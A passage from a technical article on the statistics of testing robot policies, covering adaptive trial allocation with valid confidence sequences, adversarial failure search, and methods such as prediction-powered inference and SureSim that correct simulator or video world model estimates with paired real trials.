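| 0.5 | 76.4% | 18.3 points |
| 0.1 | 71.3% | 19.9 points |

The tester can next try the brightness that would most reduce uncertainty about average performance across expected use. This saves trials when performance changes smoothly with brightness. But if the camera suddenly loses the object below a certain brightness, a smooth model may predict success where the robot always fails. Anwar and colleagues avoided Gaussian processes because they typically scale poorly to larger inputs. Neither type of model guarantees that its uncertainty ranges contain the true success rate as often as stated.

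### Intervals that remain valid

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that results do not influence how many trials each condition gets. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) describes two ways to remove this assumption when analyzing the difference between two systems. The same methods work for one policy's score.

The tester can give each condition a probability before every trial, using only earlier results, and draw the condition at random. Multiplying the trial's score by

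(share in use) / (probability of choosing that condition)

makes its expected value equal to the policy's average score, however the probabilities change during the test. A confidence sequence or e-process for bounded scores then remains valid at any stopping time. The tester must record the probabilities, and no condition that occurs in use can have a probability of zero. Always testing the condition with the highest predicted information gain breaks this rule.

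When successes are common, reweighting failures is usually better than reweighting successes. With half the trials in each kind of light, reweighting successes gives a standard error of 8.5 points after 100 trials, because the estimate rises and falls with the number of bright trials. Reweighting failures and subtracting the result from 100% lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. Hait's augmented score achieves a similar reduction by subtracting a predicted score for each condition before reweighting.

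Large weights also slow down a test against a pass mark. With a pass mark of 90%, the evidence can grow by

1 + λ · (0.10 − weighted failure),

where λ must be small enough to keep this above or equal to zero after any result. Without reweighting, 29 straight successes can bring the evidence to 20. With half the trials in dim light, a bright failure has a weight of 1.8, which limits λ and raises the requirement to 53. A tester who only wants to pass a nearly perfect policy should therefore draw conditions in their natural proportions.

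Alternatively, the tester can keep a separate confidence sequence for each condition. The tester can then choose conditions by any rule based on past results and change each condition's share after the test. But the conditions must split the error rate, and their uncertainties add up. With four equally common and equally variable conditions, the combined interval is at least twice as wide as a single pooled one, so matching the pooled width takes at least four times as many trials. Hait notes that sharper methods exist for testers who need only the overall average.

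| Method | Error guarantee | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling, numbers fixed in advance | Yes, with a suitable interval | Correct shares |
| Importance sampling, q fixed in advance | Correct on average; the interval needs separate justification | Correct p and q; no missing failures |
| Adaptive choice with a reweighted confidence sequence | Yes, at any stopping time | Recorded probabilities; bounded weights |
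| A confidence sequence for each condition | Yes, under any selection rule based on past results | Results within a condition stay comparable |
| TS-Neyman with ordinary intervals | Only for large samples | Enough trials in every stratum |
| Neural network or Gaussian process | No | A model that fits the policy's behaviour |

### Finding failures and counting them

A developer who wants to fix a policy can search directly for conditions that make it fail. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained a program to do this in a driving simulator. It found that dense fog disabled the car's perception and made the car stop in the middle of driving. Finding this fault is useful, but the search doesn't measure how often the car would meet such fog.

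Ten failures found by an adversarial search could come from a policy that fails once in 100 trials or once in ten million. The search seeks out failures however rare they are, so the number it finds depends on the search method as well as the policy. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a driving benchmark, for combining failures in ordinary and critical cases without relating the number of each to real traffic. Even a search that records its probabilities can give a misleading failure rate. In the 2023 study, Feng and colleagues found that one way of training the adversarial traffic produced more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate.

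A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a policy is reliable unless we know which conditions it covered. If a policy fails in 1% of the possible conditions, 100 uniformly random trials have a 37% chance of missing them all. A search that keeps testing one part of the range may never find them.

The competency test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to certify coverage. It assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar cases, and it places cases closer together where the risk is higher. The stated confidence depends on this assumption, which passing the cases does not verify. Autoware passed all 36 cases in which another vehicle cut in front. Even if those cases had been a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 8%.

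A search is most useful for planning a separate measurement. After finding the fog fault, a tester can run new trials with more fog than usual, record how much more, and reweight the results to match how often fog normally occurs. If fog occurs on 0.5% of drives and the car stops in 20 of 50 randomly chosen foggy trials, fog causes a failure on about one drive in 500.

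## Using simulators to reduce real trials

A simulator can run thousands of trials in the time a robot runs a few dozen, but the simulated success rate may differ from the real one by an unknown amount. The tester can estimate this difference by running some conditions both on the robot and in the simulator, then use the estimate to correct the result of a much larger simulated test. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

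### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

The tester draws n conditions at random from the mix expected in use and runs each one twice, once on the robot and once in the simulator. The tester then simulates N further conditions from the same mix. If Yᵢ is the real score in condition i and fᵢ the simulated one, the estimate is

(average of the N further simulated scores) + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

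Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 of 50 real trials (80%) and in 45 of the 50 matching simulated trials (90%). In 5,000 further simulated trials, it succeeds 88% of the time. The simulator overestimates success by 10 points in the paired trials, so the corrected estimate is 88 − 10 = 78%. This is slightly below the real result of 80% because the 50 paired conditions were a little easier in simulation than the 5,000 others.

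The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is. Its variance is

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n.

More simulation shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends on how much the simulator's error varies between conditions. A simulator that always scores 0.1 too low would be as useful as a perfect one. But if simulated and real scores are only weakly correlated, subtracting one from the other adds noise and can make the estimate worse than the plain average of the real trials.

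The tester can avoid this by giving the simulator a weight λ:

(real average) + λ × (average of further simulated scores − simulated average in the pairs).

This weighted version is a control variate estimator. Let ρ be the correlation between real and simulated scores in the same condition, and let σ_Y and σ_f be their standard deviations. With unlimited simulation, the best weight is ρσ_Y/σ_f, and the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − ρ²) × σ_Y²/n. The n real trials then give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) real trials without simulation.

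| ρ | Value of 50 real trials, best weight | Value of 50 real trials, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 263 | 250 |

The last column assumes that real and simulated scores vary equally. In that case the unweighted correction helps only if ρ is above 0.5.

If the tester runs N further simulated trials instead of an unlimited number, ρ² in the formula becomes ρ² × N/(N + n), so ten simulated trials per real one give 91% of the possible reduction in variance. The tester should set λ from earlier data, because choosing it from the paired trials themselves introduces a bias that matters when n is small. The prediction f can also come from another source, such as a Q-function fitted to the logs, as long as the tester fixes it before the paired trials.

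### The correlation that matters

Here ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results across single trials of one policy. Most published tests of simulators instead report the correlation between simulated and real average scores across several policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which proposes a way to judge simulators for robot policies, also uses ρ, but for a correlation of success rates.

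The correlation between simulated and real results across policies can differ completely from the correlation within one policy. Suppose five policies succeed in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of real trials, and a simulator reproduces all five rates exactly, so the correlation across policies is 1. If the simulator fails in different scenes from the real robot, the correlation within each policy may still be zero, and simulation then saves no real trials of any of them. Pooling the trials of all five policies would still give a correlation of 0.32, so the tester has to calculate the correlation ρ from trials of the policy under test alone.

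Chance in the outcome of each trial also limits ρ. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time in half of all scenes and 65% of the time in the other half. Even a perfect simulator can predict only which scenes are riskier, not which trials will fail. If each scene is simulated many times and the results are averaged, ρ is 0.375, and 50 real trials are as informative as 58 without a simulator. If each scene is simulated once, ρ is 0.14, and the 50 trials are as informative as 51.

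Xu and colleagues tested the unweighted correction on a real grasping task, using a simulator built from a phone scan of the workspace. They compared estimates from three sets of 20 paired trials for each of two policies. With the correction, the standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5, and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0, an earlier model in the same family.

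Their paired outcomes suggest that much of this improvement was luck. For π0.5, the robot and the simulator both succeeded in 29 of 60 conditions, both failed in 12, and disagreed in the other 19. That gives a ρ of about 0.32, compared with about 0.48 for π0, which had 15 disagreements. At these values, the unweighted correction should make a 20-trial estimate slightly less precise, raising the standard error for π0.5 from 10 points to about 12. Three estimates are too few to measure a spread reliably. With the best weight, the simulator would have made each real trial worth about 1.1 trials for π0.5 and 1.3 for π0.

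### SureSim

The October 2025 paper *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* turns the correction into a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. Its method, SureSim, gives every condition one score. A condition that only the simulator ran keeps its simulated score f, while a paired condition gets

f + [(n + N) / n] × (Y − f).

The factor in square brackets makes up for the conditions that have no real trial. These scores all lie within a known range, so SureSim can apply the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to them. A two-stage version instead computes one interval for the simulator's average error and another for the simulated average, then adds the two intervals. It needs far more simulation to reach the same interval width, but it lets the tester stop the real trials early by using a confidence sequence for the average error.

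SureSim also has a hedged variant for testers who don't know whether their simulator is useful. It assigns three quarters of the error rate to the SureSim interval and a quarter to an ordinary interval from the real trials alone, then reports their overlap. If the simulator is useless, the result is at most roughly a fifth to a third wider than an ordinary interval that uses the full error rate.

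The hardware experiments tested two policies on a robot arm, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with a 3D model of each. One policy had learned to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The other was π0, fine-tuned to put seven kinds of object in a box. Scores included partial credit, and each 90% confidence interval used 60 paired results.

| Policy and conditions | ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
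|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 700 further simulations narrowed the average interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Each of the policy's 60 results averaged five real trials, so each interval still required 300 real trials. Simulating more than about 500 further conditions barely narrowed the interval for π0, because it was already close to the limit set by the 60 pairs.

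The last two rows differ only in whether they include the fourth starting position. π0 scored 0.98 on average from the first three positions, which left very little variation for the simulator to predict. The overall average of 0.83 implies a score of about 0.35 from the fourth. Most of the simulator's value in the row with all four positions therefore came from predicting that the fourth was hard. Stratified sampling by starting position would have removed about 54% of the variance without a simulator, compared with the 35% that the simulator removed.

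The further simulations also used different objects, about 2,100 from a public collection, because the team had no 3D library that matched its 120 real objects. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.82 on models of the real objects and 0.77 on the collection, which lowers the corrected estimate by about 5 points. This adjustment is right if the 120 objects happened to be easier than typical kitchen items, but wrong if the collection is harder than those items. SureSim's guarantee doesn't cover that error, because the guarantee assumes that both sets of objects come from the same distribution.

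The paper compares SureSim with an earlier control-variate method for self-driving cars, which calculates intervals by estimating the variance from the data and putting it into Chebyshev's inequality. On artificial data with a known average, the share of these intervals that contained the true value fell below the stated confidence level as the amount of simulation grew. They failed mostly when they were narrower than SureSim's. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% also makes a Chebyshev interval about 3.2 times as wide, compared with about 1.3 times for a Hoeffding-type interval.

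### How well simulators predict real success

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) showed that a physics engine could rank policies trained only on real data. Its simulator, SIMPLER, places photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, copies real textures onto the objects, and uses a simulated arm tuned to follow recorded movements. The paper compared six policies on three tasks.

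| Score used to predict real success | Average correlation across policies |
|---|---|
| Action error on held-out logs | 0.308 |
| Simulation with randomised appearance | 0.778 |
| Simulation matched to the real scene | 0.924 |

Two of the six policies were easy to tell apart, because one came from the start of training and the other was trained to convergence. The results also depended on small visual details. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the simulator's default arm colours but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the tuned versions. When the developers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, as the simulator had predicted.

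Much of the work since then has used video world models, neural networks that predict future camera images from the current images and the robot's actions. These models avoid the labour of building each scene by hand. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested one based on the Veo video generator against more than 1,600 real trials. It accurately ranked eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy over 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For the best version, it also correctly predicted that new objects to handle would reduce success the most, followed by new backgrounds and then distracting toys. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

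However, the predicted success rates were all too low, so the tester could not have compared them with a pass mark. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the generated videos, which reduces the labour saved.

Other world models err in the opposite direction. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two, and both tended to make tasks easier than they were on the robot. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces the problem to failed grasps, which its baseline model often turned into successes. Training the model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully cut the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot. *ProWorld* (2026) adds simulated failures to the training data to address the same problem and reports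 a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates across three policies and four tasks. Because the direction of the error varies between models, a tester can't reuse a correction from someone else's study.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983, for six policies from the RoboArena benchmark, each run in the same 90 sessions. The model received each policy's whole action sequence, so the policy never had to react to a predicted image. This is an easier test than running the policy inside the model, where one wrong image can change every later action. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only six policies, with a 95% interval from about 0.85 to nearly 1.

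Correlations are not this high for every set of policies. Badithela and colleagues used a world model's scores as the starting estimates for one of their AnyRank rankings, also on RoboArena data. Across six policies, these scores had a correlation of 0.05 with the real results. The six policies' real average scores ranged only from 0.35 to 0.46, so the differences to detect were much smaller than in most published tests. The poor estimates did not affect AnyRank's error guarantee.

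Technical settings can matter as much as the choice of policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order, when they generated each prediction in two steps. *Physical Canvas* (2026) raised its average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89 by also training the model on state data. It compared results in batches of 20 scenes, so the 0.89 describes averages and doesn't give the ρ that determines how many real trials a tester can save.

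### Betting on simulator predictions

Chen, Mahboob and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, estimate performance with a weighted average of real scores only. They use simulators to set the weights and do not pair any trials.

Before each real trial, a bank of simulators predicts the policy's average score m and the variance v of a single trial. The method bets that the next real score will fall on the same side of the current estimate as m does, with a stake of

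b = κ × |m − current estimate| / v, up to a maximum of 1,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls caution. After the trial, the new estimate is Σ(b × score) / Σb over all trials so far. Simulators that predicted the real score well gain influence over the next m.

Suppose the simulators predict a success rate of 80%, so v is 0.16, and κ is 0.5. The next trial's stake is 0.31 if the current estimate is 70%, but only 0.03 if it is 79%. The estimate therefore moves freely while it is far from the simulators' prediction and almost stops once it gets close. This helps if the prediction is right. If the true rate is 60%, the estimate can get stuck near 80% until the bank's prediction changes.

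The paper's first theorem says when the weighted estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the plain average of n trials:

σ²/n − Σ wₜ²σₜ² > (bias)².

Here wₜ is trial t's share of the total stake, σ² is the variance of one score, and σₜ² is its variance given that share. The left side is the reduction in variance, and the right side is the squared bias caused by the relationship between weights and scores. If the weights were unrelated to the scores, unequal weights could only increase the variance. For example, giving half of 30 trials double weight produces the same variance as 27 equally weighted trials. Any gain must therefore come from letting earlier results influence the weights, which also creates the bias. Prediction-powered inference removes the simulator's bias, while this method allows some bias because doing so may reduce the variance more.

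In the robot test, a policy controlled a low-cost arm that moved a bucket 102 mm to a target. Chen and colleagues measured the placement error with motion-capture cameras in 119 trials and treated the average as the true value. They then applied each method to 90 overlapping runs of 30 consecutive trials. Their "simulators" were banks of made-up probability distributions with no connection to the robot. Most banks gave a smaller estimation error than the plain average, particularly in later trials, but a bank of 17 distributions deliberately skewed to one side did not.

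This is weak evidence for robots in general. The 119 trials contain only three non-overlapping runs of 30, and the reference average comes from the same trials, with a 95% margin of error of ±13%. The result is still plausible, even without any knowledge of the robot, because a broad bank acts like a prior: it includes some distributions close to the real one, and the real scores quickly favour them.

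The method also provides a warning signal called wealth, which works like an e-process and rarely reaches 20 if the bets have no real advantage. But wealth grows slowly: even if the estimate stayed 10 points below a true success rate of 80%, wealth would take about 100 trials to reach 20 with a well-chosen stake. A tester therefore learns little from low wealth after 30 trials, and high wealth doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The method gives no confidence interval, so a tester can't use it to approve a policy.

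### When simulation can replace real trials

Simulated trials can safely replace real ones in decisions that later real trials will check, such as which candidate to try first or which conditions to test more often. They can also reveal hazards. In simulations with the Veo model, the Gemini Robotics Team saw a policy touch a person's hand while reaching for a block, and close a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team then reproduced both behaviors on the real robot with props.

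For an approval, simulation can replace only part of the real test, and the tester needs paired trials to measure how much. A pilot of 20 or 30 pairs shows whether the variance of Y − λf is clearly smaller than the variance of Y. If it isn't, more simulation won't help. A pilot can't measure the saving precisely, because an observed ρ of 0.7 from 20 pairs is consistent with true values from about 0.37 to 0.87. Across that range, each real trial combined with simulation would be worth between 1.2 and 4 real trials alone. The tester should therefore plan for a modest saving and use the final interval to decide whether more real trials are necessary.

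The tester must also finalize the simulator before running the pairs used to measure its error. If a developer adjusts the lighting until the simulator agrees with those pairs, the measured error will be too small and the correction will fail. Each new version of a policy needs new pairs, since a simulator can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another, as Octo-Base's results with different arm colours show. Comparing the average error across conditions also helps. If the simulator overestimates performance by 2 points in bright light and 30 points in dim light, its overall correction is right only for the mix of lighting in the pairs.

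Simulation helps least with very reliable policies. Suppose a policy succeeds in all 59 paired trials, each run both on the robot and in the simulator, and then in a million more simulated trials. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the policy succeeds in the simulator but fails on the robot in at most 5% of conditions. The lower bound on the real success rate is therefore 95%, the same as from the 59 real trials alone.

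The time saved on trials also has to exceed the time spent building the simulator. A 20% reduction in a 300-trial test saves 60 trials, or about four hours at the manual rate of 15 an hour. Modelling 120 objects and calibrating the cameras could easily take longer than that, so a simulator built for one test may not save time overall. Building one makes more sense for a team that will test many versions of a policy on the same tasks.
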